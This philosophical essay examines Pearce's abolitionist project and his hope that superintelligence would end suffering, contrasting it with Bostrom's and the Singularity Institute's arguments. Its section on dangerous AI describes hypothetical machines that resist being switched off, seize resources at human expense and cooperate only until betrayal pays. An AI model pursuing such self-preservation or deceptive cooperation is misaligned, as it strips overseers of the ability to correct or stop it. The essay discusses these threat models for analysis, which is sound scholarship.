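# The abolitionist transhumanist expectation that superintelligence would end suffering

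## The goal of ending suffering and the argument about dangerous AI

Abolitionist transhumanism is the view that technology can and should end involuntary suffering for all sentient beings. Transhumanists in general want to use science to change the human condition, for example by slowing ageing or raising intelligence. The abolitionists among them give priority to ending suffering, including that of farmed and wild animals. Their best-known advocate is the philosopher David Pearce, who set out what he calls the abolitionist project in a manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), and has written most of the literature on it.

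Pearce at first looked to genetic engineering to end suffering. By 2012 he was also arguing that a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, would act to end suffering if it understood what suffering feels like. Others who thought hard about superintelligence in those years expected something much worse. The Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013), associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, warned that a machine could be enormously intelligent and indifferent to everyone's welfare. The two positions conflict, but they overlap more than they seem to.

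### Hedonic tone, set-points and gradients of bliss

Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. Pearce calls the neutral point between the two "hedonic zero". The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already argued in *Methods of Ethics* that anyone who ranks pleasures by amount has to assume a "perfectly neutral feeling" to measure them from. Philosophers disagree about whether pleasures have a common quality to measure. Labukt (2012) reports in *Hedonic tone and the heterogeneity of pleasure* that most contemporary writers think pleasures share nothing except that people like them or pursue them for their own sake, though he thinks these writers have dismissed the older view too quickly. The numbers assigned to feelings below are therefore only a convenience.

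Pearce relies heavily on the idea of a hedonic set-point, the level of well-being to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. In talks published as HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), he argued that better surroundings alone can never end suffering, because genes hold each person near a fixed level. He claimed that people given wealth, eternal youth and even superintelligence would on average feel little better than their hunter-gatherer ancestors did. He pointed to twin studies, suicide rates, and research suggesting that people paralysed in an accident are no unhappier six months later than they were before it.

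In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) agreed that happiness set-points differ between people and are partly inherited, but found that they can change. In a German sample followed for 17 years, 24% of people ended up significantly above or below their early baseline. Unemployment, divorce and the death of a spouse had long-lasting effects on life satisfaction. Diener and colleagues also re-examined data from the classic 1978 study and found that the paralysed group was less happy than the controls by about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call a large difference. A recent study of young twins, *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, estimated the heritability of well-being at about 50% in two rounds of measurement and 26% in a third.

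So Pearce understated how much circumstances matter. This doesn't undermine his programme, which requires only that genes substantially influence the set-point and that someone could learn to change them. But the claim that nothing else would help much now looks much weaker.

One objection to abolishing pain is that pain is useful because, for example, it makes people take their hands off hot stoves. Pearce's answer is what he calls gradients of bliss, in which creatures would still feel some things as better than others, but all of them would be pleasant. He argued on HedWeb that sensitivity to differences between feelings guides behaviour, and that their absolute position on the scale doesn't matter.

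Take three events in somebody's week. A dental abscess feels like −8, a missed train like −1 and dinner with friends like +3. Now suppose that genetic engineering raises everything this person feels by 20 points:

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dental abscess | −8 | 12 |
| Missed train | −1 | 19 |
| Dinner with friends | +3 | 23 |

Adding 20 points to every feeling preserves their order and the gaps between them. Missing the train is still 7 points better than the abscess, and dinner is still 4 points better than missing the train. The person has as much reason as before to see a dentist, leave the house earlier and accept the invitation. Under uncertainty, an option with probability p of a feeling worth a, and otherwise one worth b, has an expected value of pa + (1 − p)b. After the shift, its expected value is p(a + 20) + (1 − p)(b + 20), which is the old value plus 20. Since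 every option gains the same amount, the best option is still the best.

Compare wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres through electrodes. If it fixed every event at 23, all the gaps would vanish, and the abscess would give no reason to call the dentist. That is one of Pearce's grounds for preferring gradients to uniform bliss. (Another is that wireheads would have no interest in raising children.)

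Raising the scale changes how life compares with dreamless sleep, which scores zero, and Pearce intends this. A person at −8 might well prefer dreamless sleep, while a person at 12 would not. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether a brain would respond to a dip in bliss as reliably as it responds to agony, which is an empirical question. The best evidence Pearce offered was "hyperthymic" people, who are exceedingly happy by temperament without being manic, and who by his account respond appropriately to events and tend to be energetic and productive. They suggest that a raised set-point is liveable, but they are still a long way from a life with nothing below zero.

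Raising the set-point also has a political attraction, because nobody would have to adopt anyone else's idea of the good life, apart from accepting the change of set-point itself. In The World Transformed's *High-Tech Jainism* (2014), Pearce noted that supporters of Manchester United and Manchester City can't all have the result they want, but both groups could be happier while keeping their loyalties. He thought the same of religious and moral disagreements.

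Two moral theories come up repeatedly in arguments about the project. Classical utilitarianism is the view that people should always bring about the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Happiness and suffering count equally, so enough of either can outweigh any amount of the other. Negative utilitarianism gives priority to reducing suffering and counts happiness for much less or for nothing. In its "lexical" form, no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, and happiness matters only when choosing between options with equal suffering.

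Pearce is a negative utilitarian. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, interpreted him as holding that some suffering is too terrible for any happiness to outweigh. In a 2025 text on HedWeb, Pearce accepted the stronger label "lexical". Few philosophers take the theory seriously. R. N. Smart, who named it, objected that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, since this would involve much less suffering than everyday life does. Pearce disclaims any such plan, and his 2007 case for abolition did not depend on the theory. He called the project "Bentham plus biotechnology", after the founder of classical utilitarianism, and thought that Buddhists and ethical pluralists also had reason to join.

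### Why a very intelligent machine might be dangerous

The Singularity Institute's argument starts with how quickly machine intelligence could grow. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that people would eventually build a machine able to raise its own intelligence. Each gain would help it to find the next, and humans would soon be far behind, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. In a passage that appears in *When Machines Improve Machines*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote that a machine that improves itself also "improves the intelligence that does the improving". Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that this could lead to a machine so much more powerful than humans that nobody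 could stop it from achieving its goals.

This part of the argument is a forecast that Pearce did not share. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he expected biological minds to use AI to redesign themselves rather than be left behind by it.

If a machine did become that powerful, the outcome would depend on its goals. Yudkowsky had once expected great intelligence to bring good values, but he came to think that it need not. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave this idea its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). His orthogonality thesis states that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allowed for minor exceptions. A very unintelligent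 system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Orthogonality Thesis* uses a thought experiment to argue that such a machine is possible. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. An intelligent mind can therefore do this reasoning, and a machine could do it without the payment.

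Arbital responds to the objection that a superintelligence would notice its goal was pointless and drop it. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he is now against murder and can foresee the murders he would commit. A paperclip maximiser would likewise judge a change of goal by its effect on the number of paperclips, and it would make fewer of them if it were converted to universal compassion. Bostrom described cases in which an agent has reason to change its final goals, such as when it wants others to trust it or already has the goal of becoming compassionate. But in those cases the reason for the change comes from the agent's existing goals.

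A more philosophical objection is that moral truths might motivate anyone who fully grasps them. Bostrom replied that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it would need to fully grasp moral truth. A critic can insist that such a machine isn't really intelligent, and much of the disagreement with Pearce is about what that word means. But refusing to call the machine intelligent doesn't make it safer. In Arbital's example, something that can build structures around whole stars has the same power whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

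Strange goals would be no great worry if the machine pursued them in a corner. The remaining step is meant to show why it wouldn't. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so that many different agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- staying in existence
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
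- improving one's technology
- acquiring resources

A paperclip maximiser has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then make no more paperclips. It also has reason to gather matter and energy, and humans are made of matter it could use, so it could harm them without hating them. A more modest goal would not obviously make the machine safer. In Bostrom's example, a machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

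Good behaviour early on would not prove much either. A machine that calculates the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as this helped it calculate more digits, but Bostrom warned that its conduct would "instantly take a sinister turn" once destroying them would let it calculate even more.

The conclusion is that a powerful AI is dangerous unless its makers have chosen its goals with great care. The Singularity Institute called a machine with well-chosen goals Friendly AI, and thought building one was possible but hard. None of this is an experimental result. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, not how likely they are. The alarm comes from a further judgement, which Bostrom qualified with "probably", that human values are complicated and simple goals are easier to build.

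### Three claims about technology and suffering

Hopes for a future without suffering run together three claims that need separate defences.

1. Advanced technology could end suffering.
2. Intelligent beings who have that technology will choose to use it for that purpose.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent mind will do so, including a machine to which nobody gave that goal.

None of these claims implies that suffering *ought* to end. Pearce treated "could", "should" and "will" as separate questions in his 2007 talks, and admitted on HedWeb that feasibility settles very little, since it is technically feasible to build a thousand-metre cube of cheddar cheese.

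Claim (1) is about biology and engineering. The Singularity Institute did not dispute it in principle, and a well-designed superintelligence would presumably make the engineering easier.

Claim (2) is about motives. As evidence for it, Pearce informally asked people what temperament they would choose for a future child, on a scale from −10 for chronic severe depression to +10 for lifelong bliss. He reported in The World Transformed that the average answer was about +7 or +8. This is some evidence of what parents want for their children, but weak evidence of concern for strangers or wild animals. For that concern, he relied on what he called the Principle of Weak Benevolence. He wrote on HedWeb that most shoppers who eat eggs will choose free-range ones even if battery eggs are a penny cheaper, but that sales fall off sharply if the difference is 20 pence. People will spare animals suffering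 when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. Claim (2) therefore depends on technology reducing the sacrifice that compassion requires to very little, which Pearce called "a big if".

The argument from eggs assumes beings who already care a little, so it is compatible with orthogonality. Bostrom himself thought that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Claim (3) does not make that assumption. In 2007 Pearce set claim (3) aside, calling the idea that superintelligence entails "superempathy" controversial and saying that the argument from weak benevolence did not need it.

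Only claim (3) contradicts the Singularity Institute directly. Arbital calls such views "inevitablist". In one of its examples, an AI built to make paperclips reflects on that goal, rejects it as stupid and comes to value all sapient life. Since claim (3) is about every sufficiently intelligent mind, a single possible paperclip maximiser is enough to refute it. A weaker version, that most such minds would tend towards compassion, could be true even if orthogonality is. It would remove much of the reason for alarm, but supporting it would require evidence about the minds that people are likely to build.

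A person can accept claims (1) and (2) and still share the Institute's fears. Weakly benevolent people can end suffering only if they are alive and in control when the technology arrives. If a machine with some other goal takes control before then, their benevolence makes no difference.

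## The Hedonistic Imperative, 1995

Pearce described his manifesto as a mixture of "far-fetched utopian advocacy" and "cold-headed scientific prediction". He wanted people to use technology to end suffering, and he predicted that they would.

The text is hard to date. In a preface, Pearce dated the manifesto to 1995 and said that only the replies to objections in its fourth chapter were newer. He evidently revised other parts too. The third chapter gives a figure for the drug trade at "the turn of the twenty-first century", yet it also predicts that scientists will map the human genome within the next few years. An undated and apparently earlier version of the introduction lacks a line about people choosing their future children's genes. Pearce added the replies in sequence, and the 25th mentions that the genome "has now been decoded", so the replies from that one onwards should date from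 2000 or later. The introduction and first three chapters can be dated to 1995, with some doubt about individual sentences.

### Dopamine, serotonin and genes

Pearce's programme starts from an accidental discovery in the early 1950s, when doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients a drug called iproniazid. After a few weeks many of them became exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed. Iproniazid blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and other chemical messengers in the brain, so more of them stay available, and over some weeks the receiving cells adjust. Pearce stressed that the patients did not need ever larger doses to stay happy. Cocaine users fare worse because their brains respond to the drug by changing their receptors and making less of their own pleasure chemicals. He concluded that lasting happiness would require disabling the feedback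 that pulls mood back down.

David Pearce divided the work "somewhat arbitrarily" into three stages, in order of difficulty. He didn't label them, but his sections deal with dopamine, then serotonin, then genes.

The first stage is to enlarge the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway deep in the brain that is central to reward. By Pearce's count it has only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons, and adults lose more than 10% of their dopamine neurons every decade. Feedback also limits these cells' activity. When a cell releases dopamine, its own receptors detect it and reduce further release, and other neurons inhibit the cell as well. Pearce wanted to add cells and weaken selected parts of the feedback, perhaps increasing the capacity for well-being a hundredfold to begin with. He warned that uncontrolled growth would be a tumour, and that too much stimulation of some dopamine receptors plays a part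 in schizophrenia.

Dopamine provides drive, but drive alone might produce people like "that ultimate egoist, the crack addict", so the second stage enhances serotonin function. Pearce linked poor serotonin function to irritability, violence and suicide, and he attributed the love and empathy people feel on MDMA (ecstasy) mainly to a massive release of serotonin. He wanted drugs that would make such a state last and combine it with the energy of dopamine. They would have to act slowly. He argued that nicotine, which gives only a mild high, is so addictive because the high arrives about seven seconds after inhalation, and that crack would be much less of a social problem if it took ten days to work.

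These drugs were a stopgap until the third stage, when gene therapy would make well-being hereditary by changing the germ line, the cells that pass genes to children. People would be born with happiness set-points far above anything now possible, and engineers would remove chemical triggers of pain such as substance P. Pearce thought that evolution had attached pleasure to whatever helped genes spread, and that future people could change what made them happy to suit their own ideas of who they wanted to be.

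Pearce admitted that some of his neuroscience was "simplistic to the point of parody". It is weakest in the first stage of his programme. He wrote in the first chapter that dopamine is not itself a "pleasure molecule", and in the 34th reply he distinguished a dopamine system for "wanting" from an opioid system for "liking". If wanting can increase without liking, people with a much larger dopamine system might pursue things much harder and enjoy them no more than before. The first stage, which he ranked as easiest, might therefore do little to make anyone happier. Pearce also planned to enhance the brain's opioid pathways, so the wider programme is compatible with this correction.

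### Why the wired rat was not the model

When experimenters put electrodes in the pleasure centres of a rat's brain and let it control the current with a lever, it will press the lever for days, in preference to food, sleep or sex. It doesn't seem to get bored. For Pearce this was evidence that unbroken pleasure is biologically possible. (By his own later distinction, it shows more directly that the rat keeps wanting the current than that it keeps enjoying it.)

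Pearce still refused to make the rat his model, mostly for practical reasons. He thought most people are "intellectually quite snobbish" about pleasure and want to be happy about something, for what they take to be good reasons. They would dismiss the project if they pictured it as a room full of electrodes. He also thought idleness was avoidable, because raising dopamine function tends to increase the range of activities that people find worthwhile. In the 14th reply, he gives a moral reason. Animals may be suffering on other planets, and beings lost in bliss could not rescue them, because that would take advanced technology and a very long time.

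Pearce did not argue here that uniform bliss would be bad for those who had it. He called wireheading a "legitimate lifestyle choice" by utilitarian standards. In the 34th reply, he allowed that people's distant descendants might settle into constant bliss once machines did all the necessary work, and he recommended gradients as "a more practical stopgap". So the gradients that distinguish his programme from wireheading may be temporary.

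### The last unpleasant experience

In both versions of the introduction, Pearce forecast that the biological basis of suffering would disappear "over the next thousand years or so". In the first chapter, he predicted that the last unpleasant experience on Earth, possibly a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate, would occur at an "exactly dateable" time. He called this one of his few precise and potentially falsifiable predictions, and expected the event "well before the end of the fourth millennium" (the year 4000). He wrote that abolition by the end of the third millennium might be technically feasible, "though in practice unlikely".

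These dates conflict. A thousand years from 1995 is 2995, almost the end of the third millennium, so Pearce forecasts in the introduction what he calls unlikely in the first chapter. He later shortened his timescales, though in a 2025 interview he still feared that suffering had "at least several centuries left". His prediction is also less precise than it sounds, because he meant that the end of suffering would have a date but didn't claim to know it. Nobody can show him to be wrong before the year 4000.

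Pearce compared abolishing suffering to eradicating smallpox. Smallpox was caused by a single virus, while suffering takes many forms, but Pearce argued that these forms depend on a few ancient brain mechanisms that are much the same across vertebrates. If he is right, engineers need to find a manageable number of molecular targets rather than a separate cure for each kind of suffering.

Ending all suffering would mean reaching every animal that suffers. In 1995 Pearce proposed doing this with self-reproducing microscopic robots and genetic engineering, perhaps using retroviruses to carry the new genes. He did not foresee gene drives, which can spread a chosen gene through a wild population even if it makes the animals less likely to survive or breed. In 2025 he said that the idea of changing whole species this way would once have struck him as "biologically illiterate". Gene drives have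 made his plan for wild animals easier to imagine, although only for species that reproduce sexually.

Pearce's plan had no place for predators in their existing form. He thought it indefensible to keep breeding cats, tigers and lions, and he would have kept herbivores in managed habitats, with long-acting contraceptives to limit their numbers. He expected change sooner for farmed animals. Within about a hundred years, he predicted, biotechnology would produce food as good as meat at a competitive price, and people who no longer wanted meat from animals would find the arguments for animal rights compelling. He expected this even if the rest of his forecast failed. Thirty years later, Pearce complained that cultured meat was painfully slow to reach supermarkets and that factory farming was still spreading.

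### Two arguments for the programme

The first argument is about means and ends:

1. People spend much of their lives trying to be happy, often while describing their goal as something else.
2. Changing their surroundings can't make them happy for long, because their feelings drift back to a set-point.
3. Changing their brains can.
4. So it is rational for them to change their brains, unless there is a moral reason not to.

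Step (1) is a weak form of psychological hedonism, the theory that people always act to gain pleasure and avoid pain. The weak form says they mostly do. Pearce supported it by introspection and admitted that the argument looked "extremely weak" at face value. He said he had never caught himself choosing an option when the thought of the alternative was clearly more satisfying, and he assumed that other people were like him. He thought even a soldier who dies for a country might fit the theory, if the soldier found the image of dying for others more satisfying than that of living on.

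An obvious complaint is that a theory that can fit the soldier's case could fit any case. Pearce replied that heroin can corrupt people of the strictest principles, as one would expect if everyone's motives depended on the same chemistry. He added that he didn't need a universal law, since a goal people pursue only some of the time is still worth pursuing efficiently.

Being pleased by the thought of something is different from wanting the pleasure. A mother who saves for years so that her daughter can train as a doctor is no doubt pleased by the thought of her daughter qualifying. But a pill that gave her the same pleasure while her daughter failed the exams would not get her what she wants. Pearce's programme is a better way to get people what they want only to the extent that they want happiness itself.

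Pearce's best answer is that nobody would have to give up their other goals. He wrote that people with stronger motivation might pursue their old goals "with far greater gusto", so the mother could have both a higher set-point and a daughter who is a doctor. That is a good reason to want the programme, but it differs from his original argument that biology was a better way to get what people were already seeking. Step (2) is also too strong, given what Diener and colleagues found about lasting changes in well-being.

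The second argument is moral and starts from Pearce's negative utilitarianism. He thought only a biological programme could realistically abolish suffering, so he concluded that people ought to carry one out. He accepted the implication behind Smart's objection, that people would have to end the world if there were no other way to end suffering, but his programme offered another way. Classical utilitarians would also want the programme, because it would produce happiness.

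Pearce tried to show that his position was more than a personal opinion. He argued that value is a quality of certain experiences, as redness is, and that brains able to produce more of it would make the world objectively better. He answered the objection that people can value things that aren't valuable by saying that an experience felt as valuable really is valuable, just as one felt as painful really is painful. But this doesn't explain why anyone is obliged to produce such experiences in others, and he ended the chapter less confidently, allowing that values "may all just be glorified tickles".

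Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that people have good reasons to abolish suffering. In the preface, Pearce went further and called the programme "our natural destiny". That phrase may be a later addition, since the preface mentions works of his from 2007 and 2008, but the idea is older. In both versions of the introduction, he wrote that pain is "destined to disappear into evolutionary history". Calling this destiny turns a recommendation into a forecast that holds whether or not people follow the advice. Yet in the same introduction he wrote that society would have to choose how much suffering to keep.

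At the end of the second chapter, Pearce wrote, "Mixing up prediction and prescription is usually a recipe for confusion". In the 29th reply he separated the two, advocating an end to involuntary suffering and predicting an end to all suffering. The prediction therefore needs evidence about what people will choose.

### From each person's happiness to everyone's

Even if each person wants to be happy, it doesn't follow that each person wants everyone to be happy, or that humanity will bring this about. *If Psychological Hedonism Is True*, an unsigned and undated reply to the manifesto, tries to close this gap. It argues that nobody who vividly understood what suffering is like could prefer it to happiness and, following the philosopher Richard Brandt, that such understanding is part of being rational. Someone who understood other people's suffering equally well could not choose that either.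 It concludes that rational people would care about everyone's happiness as much as their own.

The author also thinks people understand suffering only while they are in it, which creates a problem for the argument. On that view, someone who fully understood a stranger's pain would be in pain too, and could escape by helping the stranger or, usually more easily, by ceasing to understand. The conclusion also applies only to people who meet a demanding standard of rationality, while the forecast covers everyone. Pearce made understanding central to his own 2012 argument, but he didn't rely on it in 1995. In the 28th reply, he agreed that seeking happiness doesn't mean seeking it for everybody.

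Pearce expected other pressures to persuade people. In the third chapter he pointed out that drug companies could make a lot of money by treating ordinary unhappiness as an illness. He imagined a diagnosis of "hypo-hedonic disorder" that might cover another 30 to 40% of the population. He also thought virtual reality would show people that the problem was in their brains, because they would still be discontented once they could have any surroundings they liked.

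Pearce's most developed reply, the 31st, addresses the objection that ambitious parents would choose genes for intelligence, looks and competitiveness rather than happiness. He argued that even these parents would prefer a cheerful child to a miserable one, other things being equal, and that depressed children compete badly. He expected most parents to choose only modest improvements at first, but thought the norm would rise over the generations because parents usually want a better life for their children than they had themselves.

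This is plausible as an argument about averages, but the forecast covers every case of suffering. If 99.9% of a population of 10 billion had genes that made suffering impossible, 10 million people could still suffer. Similarly, the 32nd objection is that some people will go on having children in the old way, for religious reasons or by accident, and will pass on the old genes. Pearce accepted that this was probably correct. He answered that people would also cure ageing, that the planet would then fill up, and that any society without ageing would have to control reproduction strictly. Creating a child capable of suffering would then take deliberate planning. He suggested that biotechnology could reduce people's desire for children where they could not have them.

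This adds a great deal to a theory that began with people's wish to be happy, because abolishing suffering now depends on a cure for ageing and on social control over who has children and how. Such control is also hard to reconcile with the 29th reply, in which Pearce rejected compulsory happiness and said that abolitionists could call themselves "fanatical libertarians". He has not found an easier solution since, and in 2025 he cited the same problem as a reason for pessimism about timescales, because the old genomes will persist unless all prospective parents worldwide accept gene editing.

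In the 28th reply, Pearce suggested that even selfish people might abolish suffering, because discontented neighbours are dangerous and everyone benefits when others are happy and kind. Once happiness requires no sacrifice from anyone, he argued, "only sustained malevolence, not mere egoism" could keep the old cruelties going. He described this as scenario-spinning rather than proper game theory. The argument has some force for people but much less for wild animals, whose misery threatens nobody and who have no parents choosing their genes. Their suffering would continue if humans were merely indifferent, and by his own account most of the world's suffering is in other species. To end it, people would have to decide collectively to rebuild nature, and support for that has to come from the weak benevolence he described in 2007.

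### Computers and robots

In the first three chapters, machines appear mainly as tools, such as the microscopic robots, or as servants and entertainment for people whose brains have been improved biologically. None of them decides to end suffering. Pearce still expected machines to overtake humans intellectually. In a passage about animals in the first chapter, he referred to humanity's "phenomenologically impoverished silicon etc intellectual mentors centuries hence", meaning machines that would be cleverer than humans but would experience little or nothing. He mentioned them only to say that humans would matter more than they did, because humans can suffer, and he didn't ask what such machines would do.

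Pearce came closest to the question when he made fun of people who assume that robots will "feel" superior and "want" to dominate humans. He thought they were projecting the habits of primates onto machines. That is a fair criticism of many films, but it doesn't answer the Singularity Institute's later warning, which doesn't depend on machines having feelings.

Pearce discussed artificial minds more in his replies to objections. In the third, he cited simple robots that learn to avoid damage, presumably without feeling anything, as evidence that bodies could protect themselves without pain. The 33rd objection, which he credited to Tom Murcko, suggests that morality may have "attractors", so that most sufficiently intelligent life forms would discover the right way to behave and some would follow it. This is close to the view that intelligence brings good values, but it was Murcko's premise.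 Pearce replied that it would be nice to think that rescue from suffering was a universal law, and called the alternative a disturbing possibility.

Pearce was bolder in the 36th reply, which must date from the early 2000s or later because it answers Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom had suggested that advanced descendants of humans might run computer simulations of their ancestors, and the objection is that this would bring suffering back. Pearce doubted that a computer could produce conscious people. Even if it could, he thought these descendants would refuse, because greater intelligence would presumably include greater empathy. He called a failure to appreciate the experience of others a "profound intellectual limitation" as well as a moral one. He wrote that anyone with an inkling of what it is like to be burned as a witch would not create that experience again.

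This is the closest he came in the manifesto to saying that a superintelligence would be compassionate because it was intelligent. But he was writing about humanity's descendants, who would rewrite their own genes and build on humans' existing capacity for empathy. He called the extension of their benevolence to all sentient beings "technically feasible but speculative".

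## The abolitionist movement, 1998 to 2010

Pearce did not think of himself as a transhumanist when he wrote his manifesto. In an interview with Maitreya One, *Transhumanism 2017* (2017), he recalled that a transhumanist called Mitch Porter contacted him early in 1996 and told him he was one. Pearce had doubts, because he associated transhumanism with free-market libertarians on the American West Coast and wanted something closer to "a welfare state for bunny rabbits". The following year Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student in London, sent him some searching questions about the manifesto and persuaded him to accept the label.

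Together they founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which later became Humanity+. According to Pearce's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, they founded it in early 1998 to bring together transhumanists of all political views and make their ideas academically respectable. Pearce, who wanted to end suffering by rewriting genes, now shared an organisation with people who expected machines to overtake humans. The two sides didn't necessarily learn much from each other. Pearce told the interviewer Vallinder (2011) that the currents of transhumanism could resemble "semi-independent solar systems".

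Pearce has repeatedly cited one clause of the Transhumanist Declaration, which he dates to 1998. In the 2009 version, which he quoted in the slides for *The Fate of the Meat World*, transhumanists "advocate the well-being of all sentience", including non-human animals and "any future artificial intellects". The clause commits them to less than Pearce wants, because someone can care about a dog's well-being without thinking that it should never feel pain. It also contains none of the three claims about whether suffering can or will end, and it mentions artificial minds only as beings whose welfare counts. In Humanity+ UK's *The End of Suffering?* (2010), Pearce asked whether the words were merely "a pious hope" or "an engineering challenge", and treated them as the latter.

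### How large the movement was

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Pearce, Pablo Stafforini, Sean Henderson and Jaime Savage founded the Abolitionist Society in 2002. *Kurzweil's Sixth Epoch Scenario* (Lyons, 2013) gives the same year, but in a quoted biography of Pearce that may come from the same source. The society was active in January 2008, when it published an interview with Pearce. Little else is known about its activities.

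In the 2008 interview *David Pearce in Conversation with The Abolitionist Society*, Pearce described the abolitionist project as "a medley of fringe writings in the scientific counter-culture". He credited the idea to Lewis Mancini, who had proposed genetically engineering a world without pain in the journal *Medical Hypotheses* in 1990. Pearce had not known about Mancini's paper when he wrote the manifesto.

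The WTA was bigger. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, reported that more than 1,100 members answered its surveys in 2004 and 2005, about 45% of them in the United States. WTA members were not necessarily abolitionists, and not all of them were optimistic about technology. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, noted that almost a third of respondents to another WTA survey, released in January 2008, expected emerging technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040".

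The only membership figures for abolitionists themselves are recent. *Suffering Abolitionism*, a page last updated in August 2024, gives about 7,000 members for one related Facebook group and 500 for another. Joining a Facebook group takes very little commitment, and the figures don't cover the years before 2010. Pearce admitted to Maitreya One in 2017 that "project" was perhaps "too grand a term", because nobody was coordinating an international effort. The movement probably consisted of a few organisers and an unknown number of sympathisers in a transhumanist association with a four-figure membership. Pearce did most of the writing, and the views below are his unless someone else is named.

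### Parents, shoppers and researchers

In his 2007 talks, *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce predicted that parents would end human suffering. They would first use genetic testing to choose among embryos and later design their children's genomes. He asked his audience to imagine setting a future child's mood on a dial, and thought that the great majority of parents would choose a happy child, if only because happy children are more fun to raise. Genes for misery would then become rarer. He told Vallinder that most of these parents probably wouldn't have "any grandiose ideology" of abolishing suffering.

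Selection of this kind could work quickly. Suppose half of all children would inherit a gene that makes depression more likely, but nine in ten of their parents choose an embryo without it. Only 5% of children then have the gene. If the next generation of parents does the same, the share falls to roughly 0.5%. Temperament depends on many genes, so selecting for it would be harder than this, but a single gene can greatly affect physical pain. Pearce's example was SCN9A, some variants of which leave a person unable to feel pain at all.

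In the manifesto, Pearce had used parental choice to answer an objection, but by 2007 it was his main reason for expecting human suffering to end. This argument is more believable because it relies on ordinary parental affection rather than a worldwide conversion to utilitarianism. But on HedWeb he conceded that it was neither rigorous nor decisive, since a cure for ageing might force society to restrict reproduction before parents' choices had ended suffering. He also expected the technology to reach poor countries quickly, because mobile phones had spread around the world much faster than radio or television. That comparison is weak because the technology requires fertility clinics, unlike mobile phones.

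Pearce gave drug designers a smaller role. He thought drugs would remain useful for finely adjusting mood, but he doubted that even the keenest abolitionist would want to medicate every child from birth.

Parents' genetic choices could not end the suffering of farmed or wild animals, so Pearce's plan also depended on other people. As in the manifesto, he expected shoppers to abandon factory farming once there was a good, cheap substitute for meat. For wild animals, he relied on the weak benevolence of people who would help if it required almost no sacrifice. Yet his 2010 article for Humanity+ UK put the cost of a living world without cruelty at several trillion dollars or more. He still thought the problem manageable, since a habitat has only a handful of "keystone predators". He expected that computers would soon be powerful enough to track everything and do the calculations, and that people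 would decide how to use the results.

In January 2008 Pearce told the Abolitionist Society that the priorities were a massive research programme with institutional funding and a global consensus in favour of abolition. He said it would be "morally lazy" to trust in "some kind of technological determinism". This position is hard to reconcile with a forecast in which parents bring about most of the change without a global consensus. It makes more sense for wild animals, because people would have to redesign them deliberately.

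The 2007 talks contain claim (1), that technology could end suffering, and a qualified form of claim (2), that people will use it to do so. Pearce said his case didn't need claim (3), that any sufficiently intelligent mind would use it to end suffering. Yet in the same text he wrote that greater intelligence brings "a greater cognitive capacity for empathy", and that "maybe" humanity's superintelligent descendants would see the abuse of animals as people now see the abuse of children. He was already attracted to the idea that intelligence leads to compassion, but he applied it to descendants of humans.

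Pearce has revised the talks since 2007, so he may have written some of these sentences later. A copy of the opening posted that November on the blog *Going toward freedom from pain and suffering* (2007) includes the sentence "I predict we will abolish suffering throughout the living world". In the current version, Pearce describes how "biotechnology will abolish suffering throughout the living world". He has dropped "I predict" and replaced "we" with "biotechnology", which brings the claim close to the determinism he warned against.

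Pearce's *Top Five Reasons Transhumanism Can Abolish Suffering* (2010) may give machines a role. According to an AI-generated abstract on Stafforini's website, the reasons include gene editing, cultured meat, and control of fertility and ecosystems in the wild. They also include an intelligence explosion through a "friendly Singularity", which "may accelerate" the end of suffering. If the abstract is accurate, Pearce had added superintelligence to his programme as a way of speeding it up. The word "can" in the title fits claim (1), but "friendly" fits claim (3) poorly, because an intelligence explosion that was bound to be friendly would not need the qualifier.

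### What Bostrom and Pearce said about superintelligence in 2007

In Andrés Lomeña's *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (December 2007), the two founders of the WTA discussed superintelligence. Lomeña asked whether the Singularity, meaning the creation of minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect, was near. Bostrom answered that neither he nor anybody else knew. He recommended giving some probability to its happening within a couple of decades, some to its taking much longer and some to its never happening.

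Pearce was less interested in the date. He told Lomeña that superintelligence should not scare people if it brings a fuller empathy for other sentient beings. He didn't say that superhuman intelligence does entail empathy, and he gave no reason for calm if it doesn't. He then referred readers to the Singularity Institute.

Pearce was no more confident when he discussed computer simulations in 2007. He found it "inconceivable" that a "Superbeing" would recreate the horrors of its evolutionary past, but he added that this was "more of a statement of personal incredulity than an argument".

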